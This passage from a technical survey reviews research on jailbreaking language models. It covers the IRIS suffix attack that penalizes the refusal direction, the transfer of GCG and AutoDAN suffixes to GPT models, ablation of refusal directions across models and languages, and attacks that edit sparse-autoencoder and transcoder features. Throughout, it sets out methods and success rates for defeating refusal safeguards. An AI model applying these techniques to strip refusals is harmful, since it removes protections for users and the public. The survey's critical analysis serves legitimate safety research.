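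So an attacker can get a universal suffix without optimizing over many requests at once, which is how Zou and colleagues got theirs. Most suffixes transfer much less well than the best one, though. Huang and colleagues put the share that transfer widely at under 10%. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found that GCG suffixes worked on other requests 51% of the time on Mistral-7B but less than 1% of the time on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B.

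### The IRIS objective

IRIS adds a penalty on the refusal direction to the usual loss. For a request $q$ and suffix $x$, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -(1-\beta)\log p(y \mid q, x) + \beta \sum_{h \in H(q,x)} \left(\hat{r}^{\top} h\right)^2,$$

where $H(q,x)$ contains the residual-stream activations at the last token of the prompt, from every layer, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is smallest when nothing is left along $\hat{r}$, as after directional ablation.

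The first term resembles GCG's loss but has a different target. Huang and colleagues ablate the refusal direction, let the model answer the request, and use that answer as $y$. The search then aims for words the model would write if it weren't refusing, which addresses Xu and colleagues' objection that a scripted opening is often improbable. The term also rewards staying on topic, unlike the objectives of Cakar and colleagues.

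On Llama-3, when each suffix was used on the request it was optimized for, plain GCG succeeded 2% of the time and IRIS with GCG's search succeeded 58% of the time. IRIS still reached 50% with a stock opening as the target, so most of the gain comes from the refusal term. A version based on sparse features did worse. But the 2% baseline is very low. Lin and colleagues got 57% from ordinary GCG on a Llama-3 model of the same size by testing candidates with a judge during the search, so a careful attacker would gain less from IRIS than the comparison suggests.

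### Transfer to open models

The suffixes made on Llama-3 also worked on 82 to 90% of requests to Vicuna and two versions of Mistral 7B, compared with 8 to 44% for plain GCG. On Llama-2, they worked only 8% of the time, and plain GCG never worked.

The system prompt may explain part of Llama-2's resistance. Huang and colleagues kept its default safety instructions, which also made the weight edits of Arditi and colleagues less effective. But they gave Mistral a similar instruction, and it still complied.

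The kind of safety training probably matters more. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy tried GCG suffixes across 13 open models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently. (Huang and colleagues cite this paper for the opposite claim, that GCG transfers broadly.) Models trained on human preferences, such as Llama-2, were very hard to jailbreak even when the search ran directly on them, while models that had only been fine-tuned on example replies, such as Vicuna, were easy. Mistral is also weakly defended, so IRIS's best transfer rates among open models come from easy targets.

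### Transfer to closed models

For closed models, Huang and colleagues took whichever of 50 Llama-3 suffixes worked best on the original requests and tried it once on each of 50 new AdvBench requests. The table gives these success rates in percent, next to the rates when each suffix was used only on its own request. IRIS appears twice because its objective works with either GCG's or AutoDAN's search.

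| Attack | GPT-4o, own request | GPT-4o, best suffix | GPT-4, own request | GPT-4, best suffix | GPT-3.5, own request | GPT-3.5, best suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| IRIS with GCG search | – | 22 | – | 30 | – | 86 |
| AutoDAN | 2 | 56 | 0 | 14 | 2 | 72 |
| SCAV | 6 | 60 | 4 | 54 | 14 | 72 |
| IRIS with AutoDAN search | 54 | 76 | 14 | 52 | 56 | 90 |

The IRIS objective raises the best suffix's success rate on GPT-4o from 2% to 22% when used with GCG's search, which starts without any handwritten text. The better-known figure of 76% comes from AutoDAN's search, which starts from a handwritten jailbreak. That search reaches 56% with its ordinary objective, so the IRIS objective adds 20 percentage points. It is unclear how much of the 56% comes from the handwritten jailbreak and how much from the search.

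Choosing the best suffix matters even more for AutoDAN. Its suffixes worked on GPT-4o 2% of the time when used on the requests they were written for, while the best one reached 56%. IRIS suffixes already worked 54% of the time, so they had less to gain. The refusal term seems to make a typical suffix about as good as the best one an ordinary search finds.

SCAV, Xu and colleagues' attack on internal activations, also uses AutoDAN's search. In Huang and colleagues' rerun, it beat plain AutoDAN by 40 percentage points on GPT-4 and performed about as well as IRIS. On GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, it was little or no better than AutoDAN. If a request counts as broken when any of the 50 suffixes works, SCAV breaks 92% of requests on GPT-4o, compared with 86% for IRIS and 70% for AutoDAN. Each comparison uses only 50 requests, so the six-point gap between SCAV and IRIS is three requests.

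The results support the idea that a search targeting internal activations transfers better. The refusal term helps with both search methods and on every GPT model in the table. The advantage is large for GCG and for AutoDAN's typical suffix, and moderate when an attacker picks the best suffix or tries several.

Models that reason before answering were somewhat more resistant. IRIS's best suffix worked on 48% of requests to o1-preview, 54% to o1-mini, 66% to o3-mini and 90% to DeepSeek's reasoning model. On o3-mini, AutoDAN worked on 28% of requests and SCAV on 40%. Trying all 50 IRIS suffixes on 50 requests to o1-mini produced 538 successes in 2,500 attempts, or about 22%. An input filter blocked 1,023 attempts, and the model refused the other 939.

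Huang and colleagues consider their rates lower bounds because Llama Guard 2 misses harmful replies in code or foreign languages. But Llama Guard 2 can also overcount. One of their sample jailbreaks pairs a request about hacking a government database with a DeepSeek reply full of medical misinformation. Either the sample is mislabeled or Llama Guard 2 counted a harmful answer to a different question as a jailbreak.

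All these targets date from 2023 to early 2025. There is no known test of IRIS or a similar attack on a closed model from 2026, so its success rate against current commercial systems is unknown.

The most recent transfer test used small open models. A single anti-refusal suffix from *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* worked on 45.5% of the requests used to search for it and 31.8% of new ones, but on none when moved to Gemma-2-9B.

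An unreadable suffix found on Gemma-2-2B to make the model answer in German worked on Gemma-2-9B only 5% of the time. When a larger language model rewrote the suffix as readable text halfway through the search, the finished suffix worked on all 30 test prompts. Presumably readable text can just ask for German, which any model understands. No plain request switches off refusal in the same way, but readability may still help explain why IRIS transferred to GPT-4o much better from AutoDAN's handwritten starting text than from GCG's random-looking tokens.

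### How the benchmark changes the result

Huang and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama-3 hardened with circuit breakers, a training method that scrambles a model's activations when it starts to produce harmful content. IRIS with GCG's search succeeded on 74% of AdvBench requests. The 25% reported in their abstract is for the AutoDAN version of IRIS on HarmBench, 21 points below the 46% that version scored on AdvBench.

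Even that fall has two causes, because the judge changed along with the requests, from Llama Guard 2 to the HarmBench classifier. The GPT-4o results allow a cleaner comparison because Llama Guard 2 judged both sets. The best suffix scored 76% on AdvBench and 44% on HarmBench, so changing the requests alone caused a large drop. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, the HarmBench score was 56%. HarmBench's requests are more varied and differ from the ones the suffixes were made for.

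The abstract compares the 25% with 2.5% for GCG with full access to the hardened model. But the 2.5% comes from the developers of circuit breakers, who ran GCG without a handwritten starting text or a choice among 50 suffixes. Plain AutoDAN, which had both, reached 34% on AdvBench against this model, compared with 46% for IRIS. The refusal term therefore probably accounts for only part of the tenfold gap.

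On AdvBench, plain GCG suffixes made on Llama-3 succeeded 18% of the time against the hardened version but only 2% of the time against Llama-3 itself. Hardening should not make a model easier to jailbreak, so the judge may be labeling some of the hardened model's scrambled output as harmful.

### What predicts transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that predict whether a GCG suffix will work on a new request. For each of four models, they made 100 suffixes for each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

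Let $v$ be the refusal direction, $a_p$ the activation on a request alone, and $a_{p,s}$ the activation with the suffix added. They measured three quantities, all at the layer the direction comes from:

- Refusal connectivity, $a_p \cdot v$, is how strongly the request triggers the refusal signal before any attack.
- Suffix push, $a_p \cdot v - a_{p,s} \cdot v$, is how far the suffix lowers that signal.
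- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of $a_{p,s} - a_p$ at right angles to $v$, or how much else the suffix changes.

A logistic regression then estimated how each quantity affects the odds of success. In the table, a coefficient of $c$ means that a rise of one standard deviation in that quantity multiplies the odds by $e^c$ when the other two quantities are average.

| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
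|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna 13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 |

Suffix push has the largest effect on every model except Vicuna. Increasing it by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen and 3 on Llama 3.2. On Vicuna, the request has the largest effect, and requests that trigger a strong refusal signal are much harder to jailbreak. The orthogonal shift has a small effect whose sign varies between models. Similarity between the old request and the new one explains at most 5% of the variation.

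The effect of suffix push is less informative than its size suggests. If a model uses this direction to refuse, any suffix that works has to reduce the activation along it, so push is partly another measure of success. A better test is to add push to GCG's loss and see whether the resulting suffixes transfer more. On Llama 3.2, the average success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, and heavier weights lowered it below 1.4%. Rewarding orthogonal shift raised the number of successes from 29 to 53 in 2,000 attempts.

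These gains are much smaller than those of IRIS, which penalizes nearly the same quantity. One likely reason is that push concerns a single layer, and later layers can restore the signal, as Winninger and colleagues saw, while IRIS penalizes the direction at every layer. Ball and colleagues also average over all suffixes, most of which are weak, rather than selecting the best.

The choice of source model also affects transfer, but the evidence conflicts on whether a well-defended source is better. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on the less resistant Qwen more often than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2, and *Snare* (2026) found that suffixes made on Llama-3-8B transferred best of three sources. These results suggest searching on a well-defended model, but in Huang and colleagues' tests of plain GCG, the best suffix from the weakly defended Mistral 7B v0.1 reached 92% on GPT-3.5, while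 the best from Llama-3 reached 50%.

Wertheizer and colleagues tested whether models with similar activations are vulnerable to the same suffixes, as they should be if shared internals make suffixes transfer. Their similarity score is higher when two models agree on which prompts they place close together and which far apart. Within a model family, similarity correlated strongly with transfer (a rank correlation of 0.91). Between families the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to share slightly fewer jailbreaks.

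They conclude that shared geometry underlies transfer, but the negative correlation is evidence against this as a general explanation. Models in one family also share a tokenizer and much of their training data, either of which could produce the first result. Their score compares activations as a whole, so it could miss a similarity in how two models refuse if the models differ in most other respects.

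### Carrying the direction itself to another model

A more direct way to test for a shared mechanism is to move the refusal direction from one model to another. Copying the vector doesn't work, because the coordinates of one model's activation space have no fixed relation to those of another's. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, first run both models on the same harmful and harmless prompts. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two models' activations on prompt $i$, they find the rotation $Q$ that best lines them up,

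$$Q = \underset{Q^{\top}Q = I}{\arg\min} \sum_i \lVert Q a_i - b_i \rVert^2,$$

and use $Q r$ as the refusal direction in the second model.

Directions taken from transformers can also weaken refusal in models with other architectures. Falcon-Mamba has no attention and instead updates a running state as it reads. Removing Llama-3.1's rotated direction from it raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 10.5% to 44%. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction gave 41.5%, and removing a random direction gave 9%. In Zamba2, which combines attention with a running state, removing a transferred direction raised the share from 8.9% to 93.3%, compared with 22.8% for a random direction. The evidence is weaker for RWKV-6, another model without attention, where removing a random direction gave 32.3% and removing the transferred one gave 54.7%.

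Bosco and Srinivasan argue that the two models must share the representation because a rotation cannot create a direction. But a rotation can map any vector onto any other of the same length. Theirs was fitted on harmful and harmless prompts, so it will tend to map the difference between those groups in one model onto the same difference in the other. Their tests on unfamiliar kinds of harm are better evidence. They trained a classifier on one model's activations, rotated it into Falcon-Mamba, and tested it on a category of harm that was not used to fit the rotation or train the classifier. On the hardest category, it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 75% of the time, nearly as often as a classifier trained on Falcon-Mamba itself (78%).

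*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) transfers a refusal direction from one model to another without using refusal data from the second. The method represents the first model's refusal direction as a mixture of directions for other concepts, then rebuilds the mixture from the second model's directions for the same concepts. It consistently weakened refusal across eight pairs of models, including GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6V.

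A refusal direction found in a model can be used in a fine-tuned version of that model without conversion. Huang and colleagues took the refusal direction from Llama-3, ablated it in the circuit-breaker version, and obtained harmful answers to 94% of 50 requests.

These methods give an attacker little that is new, because they all require access to the second model's activations, and anyone with that access can compute its refusal direction in the usual way. Their results do suggest that different models distinguish harmful from harmless requests in similar ways. That similarity may be why adversarial suffixes transfer at all, but a suffix also depends on how each model processes a string of odd tokens, which may differ much more between models.

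### One direction for several languages

Within a single model, a refusal direction computed from prompts in one language works well in most others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages and computed the direction from the English versions. Ablating it sharply increased harmful answers in every language, on models from four families. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more in the other languages where the model normally refuses. An attacker who uses English prompts to find the direction and remove it from a model's weights therefore also removes most of the model's refusals in other major languages.

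Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions from different languages are roughly parallel. However, the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English, and the two groups often overlap. This would explain why translation alone can work as a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

Yoruba was the only language in the set with very few resources for training models. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested three more languages, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, on Qwen2.5-14B. Before any intervention, the model complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Ablating the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian to 99%. Adding the direction, which should restore refusals, cut compliance to 1%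 in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Ablating the Bashkir direction left compliance in English at 6%, about the same as before, and ablating the Tajik direction raised it only to 33%. The Tajik direction did raise compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, so Ivanova's conclusion that directions from such languages do not reliably control refusal in any language is too strong for Tajik. But the generally weak transfer makes sense, because a difference in means can only capture a refusal signal that the prompts produce, and harmful prompts produce very little of it in a language where the model seldom refuses.

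## Attacks through sparse features

The refusal direction mixes refusal with topic, tone and other differences between harmful and everyday prompts. Several groups have used sparse autoencoders, networks that split an activation into many narrower features, to attack only the parts that cause refusal. They have learned a good deal about how jailbreaks work inside a model, but have produced few attacks that clearly improve on removing the whole direction.

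### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rebuild a language model's activations from a small number of parts, while the model's own weights stay fixed. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses features to defend models, gives the standard form. For an activation $x$, the encoder and decoder compute

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

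The encoder turns $x$ into a list $a$ of feature strengths, and the decoder turns $a$ into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of $x$. The list is much longer than $x$, but nearly all of its entries are zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few features. The SAE in Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) has 32,768 features for activations of 2,048 numbers, and only 50 features are active at a time.

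Each feature $j$ has a fixed direction $d_j$, which is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The activation is therefore a sum,

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j a_j d_j + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error, the part that the SAE fails to rebuild.

Because nobody decides in advance what the features stand for, researchers usually have a language model read the passages where a feature is strongest and write a short label. The label describes when the feature is active, which may have little to do with how the feature affects the model's behavior.

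### Turning down one feature

To change feature $j$, an attacker multiplies its strength by a constant $c$ and leaves everything else in place, including the error:

$$x' = x + (c-1)\,a_j d_j.$$

Setting $c = 0$ switches the feature off, and a negative $c$ pushes the activation past that point. Directional ablation instead removes the activation's entire component along a direction, regardless of which features contributed to it.

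Suppose an SAE for a three-dimensional space has found three features: declining, with direction $(1, 0, 0)$; crime, with direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$; and legal language, with direction $(0, 0, 1)$. A harmful request has strengths of 5, 5 and 2, so its activation is

$$(5, 0, 0) + (3, 4, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (8, 4, 2).$$

Switching off the declining feature leaves $(3, 4, 2)$. A harmless question about a courtroom thriller, with the same amounts of crime and legal language and no declining, would have this activation. Ablating the direction $(1, 0, 0)$ also removes the 3 units that the crime feature contributes, which leaves $(0, 4, 2)$. To build $(0, 4, 2)$ from the three features, the declining feature would need a strength of −3, which no ordinary prompt produces.

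The same difference appears with the harmless question. Switching off the declining feature changes nothing, because the feature was already at zero, while ablation changes $(3, 4, 2)$ to $(0, 4, 2)$. In principle, turning down a feature should therefore do less damage than ablation.

It may also remove less of the refusal signal. If later layers use the first coordinate to determine whether the model refuses, switching off the feature still leaves 3 of the original 8 units. A negative multiplier can cancel the remainder (here $c = -0.6$ brings the coordinate to zero). But no multiplier can change a part of the refusal signal that is in the error.

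### Choosing features that cause refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with publicly available SAEs. They had to find a few useful features among the tens of thousands in each layer. The obvious method is to pick the features that are much stronger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. On Gemma, turning those features down cut accuracy on GSM8K, a grade-school math test, from 62.2% to 23.2%.

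They start from the refusal direction instead. In each layer they keep the ten features whose directions are most similar to it, which gives 260 candidates across Gemma's 26 layers. They then rank the candidates by their effect on the first word of the reply, using the metric

$$m = P(y_{\text{comply}}) - P(\text{"I"}),$$

where $y_{\text{comply}}$ is the word the model starts with once the refusal direction has gone. A feature matters if moving it from its normal strength $a_j$ to its strength under ablation, $a_j^{\text{abl}}$, would raise $m$. Running the model once per feature would be slow, so they estimate the effect from gradients, a technique called attribution patching:

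$$\mathrm{IE}_j \approx \left(a_j^{\text{abl}} - a_j\right)\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}\bigg|_{\tilde{a}_k}.$$

The points $\tilde{a}_k$ lie between the normal and the ablated activations. For each request, Yeo and colleagues average this effect over the tokens, keep the 20 features with the largest averages, and multiply those features' strengths by a negative constant.

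Attribution alone did poorly, and on Gemma it tended to select features for creativity and programming syntax, probably because it uses only one word of output. Similarity to the refusal direction was enough on Llama but not on Gemma. Combining the two made both models comply with requests from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench, according to the HarmBench classifier. Raising the strengths of the same features made the models refuse harmless instructions. Yeo and colleagues had to set these strengths directly instead of multiplying them, because a strength of zero would have stayed at zero.

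The side effects were less predictable than the three-feature example suggests. The table compares the unmodified models with the two interventions. ARC is the school science test, and the loss is cross-entropy on replies to harmless instructions, so lower is better.

| Model | Measure | Unmodified | Direction ablated | Features turned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Loss | 0.291 | 0.337 | 0.310 |
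| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K (%) | 62.2 | 59.8 | 60.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ARC (%) | 73.7 | 69.4 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Loss | 0.145 | 0.150 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K (%) | 83.7 | 84.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC (%) | 81.7 | 81.1 | 77.6 |

Turning down features disrupted Gemma less than ablation did but disrupted Llama more, even though the feature edit changes only some layers and ablation changes all of them.

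### Harm features and refusal features

Features also let researchers study harm and refusal separately, whereas a difference in means mixes them together. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) used the refusal direction's gradient with respect to early-layer activations to find the earlier features that contribute to it. On a prompt about hugging, the most influential feature was for sexual content. The refusal signal evidently depends on earlier features for particular subjects, which can activate by mistake.

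Yeo and colleagues found a set of features for each of seven categories of harm, such as fraud and physical harm. They call the features that appear in every set refusal features, and the rest harm features. There were seven refusal features on Gemma and ten on Llama. Turning down the refusal features led to more jailbreaks than turning down the harm features, even when the harm features came from the same category as the request. On Llama, turning down harm features alone hardly worked.

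Refusal features are named for how changing them affects a model's refusals. Their labels are a poor guide to this effect. Several labels concern caution or safety, but one Llama feature's label refers to advertising and promotional content.

Yeo and colleagues then tested whether harm features drive refusal features. They turned down the harm features and measured the strength of the refusal features at the template tokens after the request, where refusal features peak. If $A$ is their strength before the change and $A'$ their strength after it, the suppression rate is

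$$\frac{A - A'}{A}.$$

They also measured how far the probability of starting the reply with "I" fell.

| Model | Suppression, harm features | Suppression, random features | Fall in P("I"), harm features | Fall in P("I"), random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Turning down the harm features removes about half of the activity in the refusal features. The random sets contained 100 times as many features, but they are a less demanding control than that number suggests, because most features are at zero on any given prompt and scaling them changes nothing.

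Another problem with the split is that harm features resemble the refusal direction almost as much as refusal features do (average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23). They entered the candidate pool because of this resemblance. Turning them down therefore removes some of the refusal direction directly, and the residual stream carries the change to later layers. This overlap probably accounts for some of the 0.48 and 0.51. Active features that resemble the direction equally but are unrelated to harm would make a better control.

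### What jailbreak prompts do to these features

Yeo and colleagues next looked at WildJailbreak, a collection that includes harmful requests reworded to look innocent. About 70% of these reworded requests worked on both models. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the requests to make the harm explicit again, and compared the features on the two versions.

In successful jailbreaks, the refusal features were weaker than on the explicit versions, by 73% on Gemma and 40% on Llama. In failed jailbreaks, they were only 18% and 10% weaker. The harm features fell by just 10% on Llama in successful jailbreaks, so the model still registered most of the harmful content and answered anyway. On Gemma they fell by 49%, perhaps because SAE features are sensitive to particular words and the rewording had replaced the harmful verbs.

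The comparison for successful jailbreaks covers a minority of cases, because it leaves out the explicit versions that the models did not refuse. Gemma refused only 38% of the explicit versions, and Llama refused only 42%.

Yeo and colleagues could not get GCG suffixes to work on either model and instead used readable suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire. These reduced the refusal features by 72% on Gemma and 35% on Llama. In one Gemma example, a single word caused most of the drop, and after that word, turning down the harm features made little difference. That would make sense if the word had already broken the link from the harm features to the refusal features. An ordinary word can apparently have the same effect by itself as a feature edit, at least on a 2-billion-parameter model.

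### Limits of the evidence

A serious weakness of the attack results is that Yeo and colleagues chose the features, and computed the refusal direction, on the same prompts they used for testing. For each request, they used the 20 features that most affected the model's refusal of that request. The success rates therefore don't show what a fixed set of features would achieve on new requests. They say they aimed to explain refusal, not to measure how well the features generalize, which is fair. More encouragingly, when they repeated the feature search on WildJailbreak, they found more than 60% of the refusal features again.

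The SAEs were also a poor match for the models because their developers had trained them on the base versions of Gemma and Llama, which had not yet learned to refuse. Yeo and colleagues cite a 2024 case study by Kissane and co-workers that used the refusal direction to examine how strongly SAEs depend on their training data. To check this, they trained Gemma's SAEs for five layers further on chat conversations. The refusal direction rebuilt by the chat-trained SAEs had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original, compared with 0.86 for the base version. A cosine of 0.86 corresponds to an angle of about 31 degrees, so the features missed a noticeable part of the direction, which the attack therefore could not reach. The main attack used the base version, so chat-trained SAEs might improve it.

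The method also depends on the refusal direction both to pick the candidates and to rank them. If the model has a way of refusing that this direction doesn't capture, the search is unlikely to find it.

### Minimal sets and dormant backups

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, asked how few features an attacker has to switch off. They studied the same two models and 861 harmful prompts. For each prompt they began with the features most similar to the refusal direction and, where necessary, added more until switching them all off produced a jailbreak. They then discarded features in small random blocks, keeping a block only if it made a real difference to the probability of answering with "I". For a pool $C$ of candidates, a set $K$ already accepted and a new block $V$, that difference is

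$$\Delta = \frac{\left|P(\text{"I"} \mid C \setminus K) - P(\text{"I"} \mid C \setminus (K \cup V))\right|}{P(\text{"I"} \mid C \setminus K)},$$

where each probability is for the model with the listed features switched off.

This left 110 features for Llama, with a success rate of 70%, and 2,538 for Gemma, with a success rate of 33%. These are totals over all the prompts, so a single jailbreak needs fewer. Some features concerned harm and violence, but most had labels about programming constructs or punctuation. Either the labels are bad, or much of the refusal mechanism depends on features that nobody would pick from their labels.

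On the prompts they were supposed to matter for, 77 of Llama's 110 features and 1,656 of Gemma's 2,538 were inactive. Switching off a feature that is already at zero should do nothing. Yet when Prakash and colleagues switched off only the active features, successful jailbreaks fell from about 600 to 372 on Llama and from about 280 to 103 on Gemma.

Prakash and colleagues explain the inactive features as backups that switch on when an attack suppresses earlier ones. Other researchers had already found this kind of redundancy in language models and named it the hydra effect. The same drop could also occur if a feature is inactive on the prompt and becomes active only while the model writes its reply. But Prakash and colleagues also show a case in which switching off features in an early layer activates others in later layers, which must also be switched off before the model complies.

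Backups would help explain why Arditi's team could not stop refusal by disabling attention heads, and why the refusal signal recovered after Winninger and colleagues suppressed it at one layer. Backups are a bigger problem for attacks on features than for ablating the refusal direction, which also removes whatever a backup writes along that direction.

To find more related features, Prakash and colleagues fitted a model that takes account of pairs of features as well as single ones:

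$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i a_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle\, a_i a_j.$$

Each feature has a short vector $v_i$, and the product $\langle v_i, v_j \rangle$ measures how much two features matter in combination. Including these products raised the number of features switched off to 556 for Llama and 2,702 for Gemma, but the success rates dropped to 57% and 31%, so switching off more features evidently doesn't guarantee a better attack.

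*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) makes a related criticism of feature searches in general. A search limited to features active on a jailbreak prompt will miss any safety feature that the jailbreak has suppressed. The paper's method therefore scores features partly by how well the prompt matches what they detect and how strongly other parts of the model suppress them.

### Amplifying harm instead of suppressing refusal

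Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, instead strengthened features linked to harm in Gemma 2 2B. They started with 265 prompts with known harmful replies. A language model listed the harmful concepts in each reply, and the researchers looked for the words in the prompt whose activations pointed toward those concepts. They then collected the features these words activated in each layer, grouped features that tend to be active together, and amplified up to three features from a group at a time.

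Another language model rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. Amplification raised the rating in 17.4% of 10,306 trials. When Das and colleagues amplified the same features on harmless rewrites of the prompts, the rating rose in only 6.0%. Feature groups found from the single most harm-related word worked about as well as those found from all harm-related words. Most successes came from layers 14 to 25 of the attacked model's 26 layers.

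Amplification is a weak attack. Only 3.7% of replies that started with the lowest rating reached the highest. Das and colleagues describe it as a test of causes, not an attack, but they did not amplify random features for comparison, so some of the increase may come from any disturbance to the model. The labels are consistent with this possibility, since three effective features for a prompt about financial crime had labels about weather forecasts, graphics code and mathematical symbols.

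### Attacks on a single feature

Kazei looked for the features behind another kind of refusal, in which Qwen3-1.7B outputs a statement that a question concerns events after its knowledge cutoff. The model makes up an answer to many such questions instead. Several SAE features activate much more strongly when it refuses, including one for the usual opening words, one for apologies, and others for hedging and official-sounding language.

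The opening-word feature had by far the clearest effect. Adding its direction to the activation at the last token of the prompt changed the first word to a refusal opening on all 30 questions that the model had previously answered wrongly. The push needed was about half as strong as with a direction from a linear classifier. The apology feature was active in 97% of refusals, but pushing along its direction never produced an apology. This is further evidence against choosing features by how active they are.

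Only about a third of the altered replies went on to be real refusals. Kazei got the same share by making the model begin with the opening word, so the feature seems to control how the reply starts and little else. Pushing the feature the other way turned most refusals into invented answers. Kazei did not test any refusals of harmful requests, so it is unknown whether they depend on the same feature.

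Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CRaFT*, did attack safety refusals through a single feature, in Gemma 3 1B. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that rebuilds the outputs of the model's MLPs. Features in one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{m}^{(l)} = \sum_{j=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{j \to l}\, a^{(j)}.$$

This makes it possible to follow a feature's effect through the network. The direct effect of feature $s$ on a later feature or output $q$ is $a_s\, \partial u_q / \partial a_s$, where $u_q$ is the value of $q$. If the matrix $\tilde{A}$ holds all the direct effects after normalization, the features' total influence on the choice between refusing and complying is

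$$i = w \sum_{r=1}^{\infty} \tilde{A}^{\,r},$$

where $w$ picks out the outputs for the two choices and $r$ counts the steps in a path. Kim and colleagues averaged this influence over 100 harmful prompts on which the model was almost evenly split between refusing and complying, and then reversed the sign of the most influential feature.

The attack's success depended on the method used to choose the feature. On JailbreakBench, features chosen by activation gave success rates of 3% and 5%, no better than the 5% without an attack. The feature chosen by influence, from an early layer, gave 62%.

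The next table averages results over four collections of harmful requests. Llama Guard 4 labeled the replies, and a language model scored how specific and convincing they were, giving refusals a zero.

| Attack | Labeled unsafe (%) | Quality (0–5) | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 0.53 | – |
| GCG | 12.1 | 0.65 | – |
| Refusal direction ablated | 33.9 | 0.60 | −41.0 |
| SAE features, method of Yeo and colleagues | 41.4 | 1.37 | 0.0 |
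| One transcoder feature | 57.4 | 2.90 | +0.1 |

The table doesn't show that sparse features are better than a well-chosen refusal direction. The features won by a wide margin, but the baseline they were compared with was faulty. Ablating the direction lowered the model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by 41 points, whereas Arditi and colleagues found almost no loss on any of their 13 models. Either the chosen vector was bad, in which case the usual check on harmless prompts should have rejected it, or the ablation was done incorrectly. The low quality score is also consistent with a broken model.

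The lead over the earlier SAE method is more believable, because neither intervention damaged performance on MMLU. Kim and colleagues appear to have tuned the strength of their edit on JailbreakBench requests that they also used for testing, but the single-feature edit also did better on the other three collections. The attack succeeded on 17% to 31% of requests on two other small models, using a new feature for each.

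### Prompt attacks built on features

Yeo and colleagues treat ablating the refusal direction as the upper bound for their method and describe feature edits as attempts to approximate it. An attacker who can change activations therefore has little reason to edit features instead of ablating the direction, unless the result for the single transcoder feature is confirmed against a sound baseline.

The best comparison for prompt-based attacks comes from the work on IRIS, the suffix attack that penalizes the refusal direction. Huang and colleagues also built a version that identifies which SAE features are active on harmful prompts and which on harmless ones, then searches for a suffix that weakens the first set and strengthens the second. A third version keeps the refusal direction but first uses SAE features to strengthen it. They made the suffixes on Llama-3 and tested them on both Llama-3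 and Llama-2. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Search objective | Llama-3 | Transfer to Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | 50 | 8 |
| Sparse features | 16 | 20 |
| Direction strengthened with sparse features | 30 | 32 |

Huang and colleagues call the sparse version consistently weaker. It was weaker on Llama-3, though it still did much better than plain GCG (2%). On Llama-2, however, both versions with sparse features did better than the direction alone, at 20% and 32% against 8%. With 50 requests, the smaller gap is six requests and could be luck, while the larger is twelve and harder to dismiss. The result is promising because Llama-2 resisted nearly every other transferred suffix in these tests, but one table on one pair of models is limited evidence.

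The strengthened direction helped less when Huang and colleagues used it for ablation. Success on Llama-3 rose from 94% to 98%, or two requests.

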